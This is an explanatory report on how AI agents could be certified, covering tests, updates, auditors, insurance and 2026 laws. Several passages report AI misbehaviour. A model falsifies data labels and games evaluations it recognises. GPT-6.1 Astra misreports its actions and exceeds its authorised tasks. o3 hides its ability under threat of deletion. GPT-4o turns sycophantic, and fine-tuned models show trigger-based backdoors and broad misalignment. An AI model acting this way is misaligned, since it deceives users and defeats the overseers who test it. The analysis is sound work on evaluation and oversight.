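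Apollo Research found a large improvement in a different simulated task, involving research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting. This was partly why Apollo did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence.

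By a rough calculation, expressed awareness probably cannot explain all of the improvement. If Astra voiced suspicion in half of the welfare runs and never falsified anything in those, its falsification rate in the other half would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Awareness could account for the whole difference only if Astra also recognised the test in most of the runs where it voiced no suspicion. Given the evidence on unspoken awareness, Apollo was probably right to be cautious.

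Heidari and colleagues mention an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because its outputs referred to being evaluated so often that the results would have been unreliable.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but does not identify them. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

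The same model had become better at finishing difficult work instead of stopping early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted limits and letting it push through obstacles. The model might have looked like an improvement if OpenAI had evaluated only its capabilities.

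OpenAI's decision shows that propensity tests can stop a release, even when the developer runs them itself and loses sales as a result. It is easier to trust than a decision based on good results, because a model trying to look safe would have no reason to fail. But it means that nobody will find out how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with ordinary clients, just as employers don't find out how the applicants they rejected would have done in the job.

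### The value of a pass when some models game the test

Bayes' rule can show how much harm gaming does. Suppose half of the models that take a test are good (π = 0.5), good models pass 95% of the time (s = 0.95) and poor models pass 5% of the time (f = 0.05). A model that passes then has a 95% chance of being good. These figures are invented, and the test is much more accurate than the one in the credential example, where a pass meant a 75% chance of being good.

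Now suppose that a share g of the poor models behave well only when tested. In the test they look like good models, so they pass 95% of the time. The pass rate for all poor models becomes:

f = (1 − g) × 0.05 + g × 0.95 = 0.05 + 0.9g

If g is one half, f rises to 0.5, and the chance that a passing model is good falls to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.25), or about 66%. The table gives the results for other shares.

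| Share of poor models that behave well only when tested | Pass rate of poor models (f) | s/f | Chance that a model with a pass is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 19 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 6.8 | 87% |
| 30% | 0.32 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 100% | 0.95 | 1.0 | 50% |

If more than about 30% of the poor models game the test, a pass is worth less than the credential in the example. On these assumptions, even if half of them gamed it, the test would still be about as informative as a structured interview, the best single method in the research on hiring. However, no one has shown that a propensity evaluation achieves the assumed rates of 95% and 5%, even when models do not game it.

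Running the same test more often would hardly help. If repetition made the test perfect for every model that does not game it, s would be 1 and f would equal g. With g at one half, the probability that a model that passes will behave well in use would rise only from 66% to 67%.

Making the test harder to recognise could help much more, even if the test became less precise. Suppose half the models tested are good, and a simulation based on real work passes 90% of the good models and 20% of the poor ones, but no model can tell it from real use. A model that passed would have about an 82% chance of being good. That is a higher chance than the more precise test would give if more than about 18% of poor models gamed that test.

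None of these studies estimates g. The experiment by OpenAI and Apollo suggests that g is above zero for some kinds of misbehaviour, but nobody has measured how many models that pass a test go on to behave badly in use. To estimate that share, someone would have to keep observing certified models at work and compare their conduct with their test results.

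## What is a certificate worth after the model is updated?

A test result applies only to the version that was tested. Checking whether that version behaves at work as it did in the test takes months, and by then clients may be using a different model under the same name. Few agents would keep a certificate for long if any change to the weights, scaffold or settings voided it. But if the certificate covered every version sold under the product's name, a developer could get a good version certified and then sell a worse one.

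### Which parts can change, and who changes them

In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The agency notes that these devices can change through parts such as their models, prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The table applies a similar list to the bookkeeping agent from earlier examples.

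| Part | Example of a change | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | More training, or a switch to a new model | The model's developer |
| System instructions | A new rule on when to ask for approval | The firm that sells the agent, or the client |
| Tools | The accounting package reports errors differently | The tool's supplier |
| Memory | The agent stores notes on how a manager likes entries done | The agent and its users |
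| Retrieved data | A tax authority revises a page that the agent looks up | Whoever publishes the data |
| Safety filters | A stricter filter blocks some requests | The developer or the company hosting the model |
| Sampling settings | More randomness in the choice of words | The firm that sells the agent |

No single party controls every row, so a certifier that deals only with the model's developer can't promise much about the agent a client will use. The agent's seller may not know about every change either. The FDA asks how device makers should detect changes that an outside developer makes to the underlying model. It is also considering a voluntary scheme in which developers would give it confidential information about their models, and device makers could refer to that information in their own applications.

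An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, noted that every AI device the FDA had reviewed by then was "locked", meaning that it gave the same result each time for the same input and did not change with use. A language model that chooses its words partly at random is not locked in this sense, and neither is an agent with a memory. Behaviour may even change within a session. The FDA's paper describes a conversational system that starts with general information and becomes more directive during the conversation. A certifier that tested only new agents in short sessions would miss such changes.

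### Small changes with large effects

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study of changes between versions, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put extra formatting marks around its code. The code was not necessarily worse, but a client's software that ran it automatically would have suddenly failed.

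OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a later case involving conduct, in which an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

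The update had passed OpenAI's review. Its results on standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The release was completed on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the system instructions that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

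A certifier that had rerun the same tests would have renewed the certificate. Testing each change separately would not have helped either, if the fault came from the combination. Ten changes form 45 pairs, or 1,013 combinations if larger groups are included, so nobody can test them all thoroughly. OpenAI also expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so clients would have had no reason to check for themselves.

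That update was at least meant to affect the model's personality, but Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found effects far outside the area they had trained. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples, using 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no explanation. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it asserted that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that someone who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

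Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the answers. The content of the code does not seem to be the whole explanation, because models trained on the same flawed code did not become misaligned in this way when the user had asked for flaws, for instance for teaching. Nor did models trained on secure code. A firm that fine-tunes a bookkeeping agent on honest ledgers therefore probably runs less risk than one whose old ledgers contain concealed fraud. Other researchers have produced similar effects by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, with misalignment rates of up to 40%.

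Evaluators could easily miss such a change. The tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they would have passed a test of refusals. Asking the right questions would have revealed the problem quickly, because behaviour that occurs in 20% of answers has more than a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 14 answers. However, Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word, so thousands of tests without the trigger would not have revealed the problem.

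Inspecting the training data might not solve this either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned. The first model's creators had deliberately corrupted it, so the experiment is little help in estimating how often this happens in practice. But OpenAI says it trains its models partly on responses written by existing ones, so misalignment could plausibly spread this way.

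### What triggers a new assessment?

Regulators of other products have had to decide which changes are large enough to require a new review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. The agency generally requires a new submission for later changes. Gerke and colleagues predicted that this requirement would discourage makers from updating AI devices, partly because of the cost and partly because proposing an improvement implies that the current product has a deficiency.

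In 2022 Congress gave a legal basis to an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the maker describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and validate them, and their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. A change then needs no new submission if it follows the plan and stays within the device's intended use. Healthcare Dive adds that planned changes should be specific and verifiable. For example, the maker of a scan-reading program might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and release the updated version only if it still finds at least 95% of tumours.

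Few makers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, supports such plans, but its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that UK device regulations do not yet formalise them.

A plan of this kind does not suit an agent built on someone else's language model. The agent's maker cannot specify how the next model will differ, because the model's developer may not know yet. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, so nobody has tested the approach on one. The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, considers a range of rules, from letting makers document changes internally to requiring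 authorisation before each change. It states that it does not propose any change in policy, and the agency is accepting comments until 19 October.

The EU AI Act uses a broader trigger. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements) after any "substantial modification". The Commission's *Recital 128* page explains that this covers any change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, and any change in the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and had assessed at the start do not require a new assessment.

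If fine-tuning on code can change a model's advice about marriage, a rule covering changes that "may affect compliance" could, read literally, require a new assessment after almost any training. A firm that modifies or rebrands someone else's high-risk system may also take on the provider's obligations, according to Barnes & Thornburg. But the rule has had little practical effect so far. Arthur Cox report that the high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment and education will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The listed uses do not include ordinary bookkeeping.

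Aviation has much longer experience with certifying products that change. In the United States, a type certificate covers an aircraft's design, and each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which attests that it matches the design and is safe to fly. A design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. Any other change is major and needs fuller approval. The maker needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate substantially the whole design again.

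This system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2017 by amending a type certificate from the 1960s. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. As with GPT-4o, checking individual parts was not enough. An international panel of regulators later found that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

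All these rules rely on someone judging how much a change matters before the regulator decides whether to retest the product. Aircraft engineers can usually calculate how a heavier engine will affect a wing, but nobody can yet predict the effects of changing a language model in this way. The size or stated purpose of a change is therefore a poor guide to how much retesting the model needs. It would be safer to run a broad set of quick tests after every change and use the results to decide whether a full assessment is necessary.

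### New versions arrive faster than thorough tests

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. In a summary on generative AI devices, the FDA noted that such products may rely on models whose developers intend to change them rapidly and often.

If a certifier starts work on the day of release and takes four weeks, a version that lasts ten weeks is certified for the last six. If the certifier takes twelve weeks, each version is replaced before its certificate arrives. A developer can avoid the gap by delaying release until the tests are complete, and a client can avoid it by staying one version behind. Both options are sensible for a hospital, but the delay is expensive for a developer whose competitors release without waiting.

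A ten-week cycle therefore creates pressure to use short tests. Apollo Research's three days of testing GPT-6 Astra fit easily into that time, but a randomised trial with members of the public, like the one on medical advice, takes much longer to recruit for, run and analyse.

Suppose instead that the certifier tests only the first version and clients trust the name from then on. In the earlier example of an accurate test that no model games, a model that passes has a 95% chance of being good. If each update has a 3% chance of spoiling a good model and nobody repairs the damage, the chance that the product is still good after n updates is

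0.95 × 0.97ⁿ

After eight updates this is about 74%, slightly below the 75% for the ordinary credential in the first example. At GPT-4o's pace, eight updates take about a year and a half. The 3% is invented, and updates can also turn poor models into good ones, but even a small risk per update adds up when updates are frequent.

### Does a track record pass to the next version?

An agent's past work may be a poor substitute for a certificate if the agent did that work with an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra behaved far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in several of the tests described earlier, but GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did worse on safety than GPT-6 Astra. A client who judged each model by its predecessor's record would have underrated GPT-6 Astra and overrated GPT-6.1 Astra.

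Simulated labour markets give some idea of how quickly a reputation can catch up. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a market in which agents bid for jobs and the platform chooses between them on price and reputation. Each job gets a quality score y between 0 and 1. The platform keeps a running total of good evidence, r, and of bad evidence, s, and updates them after each job:

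r ← λr + y and s ← λs + (1 − y)

Reputation is then (r + Wa)/(r + s + W), where a is the community average, which is a newcomer's starting reputation, and W is the weight given to that average. The factor λ reduces the weight of older evidence. In one set-up, λ is 0.85 and W is 1, so a job from ten jobs ago counts only a fifth as much as the latest one.

Suppose a is 0.5 and an agent's long record of perfect work has given it a reputation of 0.93. Its developer then replaces the model with one whose work scores only 0.4, but keeps the name and the record. After five jobs the reputation is still 0.64, and after fifteen it is 0.46. If the platform had treated the new model as a newcomer, its reputation would have started at 0.5, much closer to its actual score of 0.4.

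A delay of fifteen jobs matters because an agent can do many jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues found that when agents could take on more simultaneous jobs, those with the best reputations got a disproportionate share of the work. A bad successor with an inherited reputation could therefore harm many clients before the first ratings arrived. Discounting old evidence faster would shorten the delay, but it would also make the reputation less informative about rare failures, which only a long record can reveal.

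The simulation includes a partial remedy. When an agent trains, it takes a benchmark test, and the platform updates its public reputation with the result. However, in the main experiments, training on the simulated tasks can only raise an agent's skill, so they don't include an update like GPT-4o's. Chiu and colleagues point out that, in theory, free and perfect verification would make reputation redundant. Real tests are neither free nor perfect, so clients will probably want evidence from both tests and reputation.

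A track record is partly evidence about the developer, because the same firm trains and checks each version. But that record usually covers few updates. If a developer has released five updates without a serious fault, the method used earlier for clean test runs gives a 95% upper bound of 45% on the chance that the next one will have a serious fault, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Clients can learn much more from testing the new version than from counting earlier updates that had no serious faults.

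### How people renew their certificates

People also change after they qualify, and most professions have some way of checking on them. British doctors normally revalidate every five years, mainly through appraisals and feedback from patients and colleagues. Many American specialist boards require further exams, and accountants must complete set hours of continuing education. Airline pilots have regular simulator checks, often every six months.

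Of the methods for renewing a professional licence, a pilot's simulator check comes closest to retesting an AI agent, because it samples the job itself, including emergencies too dangerous to practise in the air. Hours of continuing education show that an accountant attended a course, but not that she learned anything.

Renewal at fixed intervals suits people because most of them change slowly. A surgeon may still be competent after five years of gradual decline, and if she changes suddenly, after a stroke for example, colleagues may notice and report it. If a model were updated every ten weeks, a five-year certificate would cover 26 updates, any of which could suddenly change every copy. A successor may also have little in common with its predecessor except the name, in which case it should need its own certificate, just as a new surgeon needs her own licence.

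Employers' practices may be a better guide than product rules. Gerke and colleagues suggest that hospitals think of themselves as hiring an AI tool rather than buying one, because employers must continually assess their staff.

### Pinned versions, regression tests and expiry dates

The most direct remedy is to pin the version, meaning the client keeps using the model that passed. A client that holds the weights can confirm they are the certified ones by computing a hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes. But most clients use a model on the developer's computers and have to take the developer's word that it is the certified one. Clients also have to pin the instructions, tools and settings, and decide whether to clear the agent's memory.

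The drawbacks of pinning grow over time. A pinned bookkeeping agent avoids harmful updates, but it also misses security fixes and may not know about this year's tax rules. Developers eventually withdraw old models from their services, so a client that does not hold the weights can only postpone the change.

When the change comes, evaluators can run a regression test, which puts the old and new versions through the same tasks to see whether anything has become worse. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about this many runs of each version:

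n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs of each version, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. At the 10 cents a run assumed earlier, the smaller test costs less than $500. But if an accountant had to spend five minutes checking each result, the checking would take more than 380 hours. Evaluators can halve both the cost and the time by reusing the old version's results.

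A regression test can find only the faults that its tasks bring out, which is why OpenAI's tests did not catch sycophancy. OpenAI has since added tests for it, but the next unexpected fault will probably be different. Running the new version alongside the old one for a while can help. The FDA's discussion paper mentions "shadow deployment", in which a device runs in a live clinic without affecting patients' care. With agents, the client has to pay for both versions and for someone to compare them. The method is also harder to use with an agent that acts, because the new version cannot post its own entries and then deal with the consequences.

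Expiry dates are useful for changes that nobody announces, such as a growing memory, revised web pages or a shift in the client's own cases. They are too slow for updates, because a one-year certificate would cover about five at GPT-4o's pace. A certifier could end the certificate at the next change to the weights or after a fixed period, whichever came first. The FDA is considering periodic benchmark tests and having clinicians review a sample of the device's work. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty when it authorises a device in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would allow faster updates, but some patients would be exposed to any fault until the monitoring found it.

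Strict rules can also delay repairs. If someone discovers that a bookkeeping agent leaks clients' data, waiting eight weeks for a new certificate would leave every client exposed. A certifier could allow emergency changes as long as a full test follows, or require the developer to keep the last certified version ready. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. Restoring a certified version needs much less new testing than releasing a changed one, provided the old version doesn't have the same fault and the tools around it still work as they did when it passed.

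## Who issues the certificate, and who pays when it is wrong?

A surveyor whose licence is revoked by the licensing board loses much of their income. This gives surveyors a reason to keep working carefully after they pass the examination. An AI agent has no income to lose, so any similar penalty has to fall on a company: the agent's developer, the firm that sells or uses it, or the organisation that certified it.

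### The licence as a bond

A bond is money that someone forfeits if they break a promise. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that a good reputation can serve as one. A firm that charges more than its costs will lose that extra income if customers catch it cheating and leave. It stays honest if the future income is worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. When cheating may go unnoticed, the condition is:

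d × w/r ≥ g

Here d is the chance of getting caught, w is the extra income per year, r is the interest rate and g is the gain from cheating. The fraction w/r is today's value of receiving w every year forever.

The same condition applies to a licence. Suppose a surveyor earns $80,000 a year with a licence and could earn $50,000 without it. At an interest rate of 10%, her licence is worth $30,000/0.10, or $300,000. If a seller offers her $20,000 to overlook a cracked foundation, she does better to refuse if the chance of losing her licence is at least one in 15. A colleague two years from retirement has at most $60,000 at stake, so he would be deterred only if that chance were at least one in three.

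Reputation works as a bond only if customers notice bad work and tell others. For credence goods, a licensing board can inspect the work instead, and it can bar a practitioner from serving any client. Clients pay for this through higher fees. If boards rarely withdraw licences, d is close to zero and clients get very little protection for those fees.

*Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) describes another way in which licensing can reduce misconduct. The training that a licence requires makes careful work easier. If a proper inspection takes a trained surveyor one extra hour and an untrained one three, the trained surveyor saves less by skipping it. Training therefore lowers g in the formula, so a smaller bond is enough.

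### What takes the bond's place for an AI agent?

Fining a model would achieve nothing, and a model with fixed weights will not become more careful after a reprimand. A threat might still affect what it does, but in the chemistry test the threat of deletion led o3 to hide its ability, which a licensing board would not want.

A developer loses income if a regulator or a large customer withdraws its agent from use. How much depends on whether the ban covers one version or the whole company. Suppose a developer makes $1 million a week from a bookkeeping agent and replaces the model every ten weeks. A ban on the current version halfway through its life would cost at most $5 million. A two-year ban on all the developer's bookkeeping agents would cost about $104 million. The longer ban is a much better deterrent, but regulators might hesitate to use it because every client would lose its bookkeeping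 agent on the same day.

Liability can make a company pay even if its product stays on sale. A client that loses money can sue the developer or the deployer (the firm that put the agent to work). To win, the client has to notice the loss and show who caused it, which is difficult when different companies control the weights, the instructions and the tools. Even if the client wins, software contracts often limit damages to roughly what it paid for the service.

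A company that is held liable also cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets sells an agent that has a 2% chance of causing a $50 million loss, and a $100,000 test would cut that chance to 1%. The test would reduce the expected harm by $500,000, but it would reduce the start-up's own expected loss by only $20,000, because bankruptcy limits that loss to $2 million. A developer large enough to cover the full $50 million would have reason to pay for the test.

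Insurance can fill this gap. If the law or the client requires the start-up to carry $50 million of cover, the insurer has a reason to test the agent and to charge more for a risky one. A flat premium would instead encourage developers to take less care, because they could do so without paying more.

Agents are harder to insure than human professionals, because copies of a model share the same faults. Suppose 1,000 clients each have a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $1 million a year and will pay more than $2 million in fewer than one year in 500. If a shared fault makes all the losses happen together, the expected payment is still $1 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. It would need far larger reserves, or would limit its cover and leave clients with the rest of the risk.

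All these arrangements depend on someone finding out whether the agent is any good. That person usually works for an auditor or testing firm, which has its own reasons to be strict or lenient.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors, so auditors who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested an alternative with 473 plants.

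About half the plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' reports. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figure was usually higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when about 59% did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

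The old reports were weak evidence that a plant was clean. Out of 100 plants, 41 met the particulate limit but 93 passed the audit. Even if all 41 were among the 93, a pass raised the chance that a plant met the limit from 41% to 44% at most. If the 80% reduction in false passes under the new rules applied equally to particulates, a pass would have raised that chance to as much as 80%, without the auditors needing a better instrument.

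The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A regulator that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller improvement. An agent's honesty is also harder to measure than emissions, so a second evaluator would have more trouble proving that the first had cheated.

### Ratings that borrowers pay for

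Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the company that issues the bond usually pays for the grade. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, as Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. House prices fell much further than the agencies' models had assumed, so conflicts of interest were probably not the only cause of the downgrades.

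Customers can distort ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies approves 90% of sound bonds and 10% of unsound ones, and their mistakes are independent. An approval from one agency chosen in advance has an s/f of 9. If the issuer can consult all three and publish only a favourable opinion, 99.9% of sound bonds and 27% of unsound ones get at least one approval, and s/f falls to 3.7. An AI developer that could choose among several certifiers and keep the failures private would weaken the certificates in the same way.

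### Who tests AI agents now?

Developers do much of their own testing, as Business Standard observes in *US AI accord*. This is less independent than the old system in Gujarat, where the plant had to hire someone else to do the testing. Self-reported results still have some value. OpenAI, for example, reported unfavourable findings about its own monitor. But the developer chooses which tests to run and how to describe them, and a client can't tell what the developer left out.

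Developers also invite outside evaluators to test new models, usually on terms that the developer sets. Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra. An evaluator who needs access to the next model has a reason not to be too critical of this one, even if the developer never threatens to refuse access.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a laboratory for months, could watch a model during training and read internal results that never reach a system card. But they would work beside the people whose product they assess, and might come to share those people's views or hope for a job at the laboratory. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants, pays them itself and limits how long they stay at one site. If a laboratory chose its own embedded evaluators and could dismiss them, they would have much the same access without those protections.

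The repeat checks in the Gujarat reforms would be fairly easy to adapt, because a second evaluator can rerun a sample of the first one's tests on the same version of a model. A plant's emissions, by contrast, may have changed by the time someone measures them again. Assigning evaluators at random is harder, because it requires a pool of qualified evaluators, and few organisations can test a leading model thoroughly.

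### AIUC-1 and the certifier that sells insurance

Some companies already sell certificates for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. According to Zeltser, it has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. They include tests for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Audits are annual, and technical retests are quarterly.

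The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses an auditor from firms that AIUC has accredited. The auditor collects evidence and writes the report. AIUC does the technical testing, and it also writes the standard, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

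AIUC's founders reply that insurance keeps them careful, because AIUC would bear the losses on agents it certifies. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company is a respectable precedent. It has inspected and insured boilers since 1866, and it had good reason to be strict because it paid when one exploded. A credit rating agency, by contrast, does not have to repay investors when a bond it gave its top grade defaults.

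How well the discipline works depends on how much of the loss the insurer bears. Suppose a vendor pays $100,000 a year for certification and insurance, and its agent has a 5% chance of causing a $5 million loss. If the policy covers the whole loss, AIUC's expected payout is $250,000, so it should reject the agent or charge more. If the policy covers only the first $1 million, the expected payout is $50,000 and certifying the agent is profitable. The remaining $200,000 of expected harm falls on the vendor or its clients. AIUC would also bear less of the loss if it passed some of the risk to other insurers.

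A client may never discover that a tax opinion was poor or that an agent leaked its data, whereas a boiler explosion is hard to miss. Undiscovered losses produce no claims, so the insurer has no financial reason to prevent them. AIUC's argument is therefore strongest for sudden, obvious accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, and weakest for services whose quality clients can't judge even after receiving them (credence goods). A young company may also be tempted to certify too leniently while it builds its business, because it collects fees before claims arrive.

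Zeltser advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested the agent's controls, and to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows it covered. The standard does not define "AI agent", so vendors have a lot of room in deciding what a report covers. He also recommends asking for the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Even quarterly retests could miss a version if the vendor replaced its model every ten weeks. Vendors can pass some of the controls on safety and social effects with documents alone.

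### What the law requires in late 2026

In 2026, Illinois passed one law dealing with AI audits, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315), and California passed two, *SB 813* and *AB 1405*. The news organisation CalMatters publishes the texts of the Californian laws. The table compares all three laws with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and with an accord that the White House announced in September.

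| Measure | What it certifies | Is it compulsory? | Who chooses and pays the assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A company's procedures | Yes, for large developers from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 | An auditor | No | The company that wants an assessment |
| California AB 1405 | An auditor, by registration only | Yes, for auditors from 2029 | The company under audit |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Nothing, but developers of the most powerful models must test them | Yes | The developer, or the Commission for its own tests |
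| White House accord | A company's procedures | No | The developer |

None of these measures certifies a model, let alone an agent for a particular job. A client may know that an approved auditor has examined a developer and still know nothing about how well the developer's agent keeps books.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois as the first US state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. They apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

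Each developer has to write and publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The law does not set a maximum failure rate or a test that every model must pass, so a developer could comply with a weak framework.

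The developer hires and pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. This rules out an explicit bribe, but auditors still have the incentive to be lenient that they had in Gujarat, because a strict auditor may not get next year's contract. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. This might exclude an auditor that also insured the developer, although the Act does not mention insurance. The state already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, and legislators could extend that charge to pay auditors centrally.

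Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, but the developer may make them read it on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, and may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it doesn't affect their rights under other laws.

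California's SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end an auditor's designation, for example after a conflict of interest or a misleading report. Developers do not have to use these auditors, and the agency must state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

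Earlier drafts offered developers more in return for certification. One gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Under another, courts would have presumed that they had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Stronger protection would have encouraged more developers to volunteer and pay for an audit, but it would also have reduced what they stood to lose from a bad model, especially if they could shop around for a lenient auditor.

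From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or carrying out an audit of AI controls required by state law without first registering with the agency. Registration meets the definition of a licence used here because the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. It works more as a bond than as a screen, because auditors register by supplying information about their methods and credentials, without sitting an examination. An auditor with a profitable business would lose its income from these audits if the agency removed it.

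Registered auditors may not assess their own work, and their staff may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Their reports must list anything they could not assess and any important gaps in their access. For an audit of a model, that could include missing records of its reasoning. These rules probably don't apply to AIUC-1, which is a private standard rather than an audit of compliance with state law.

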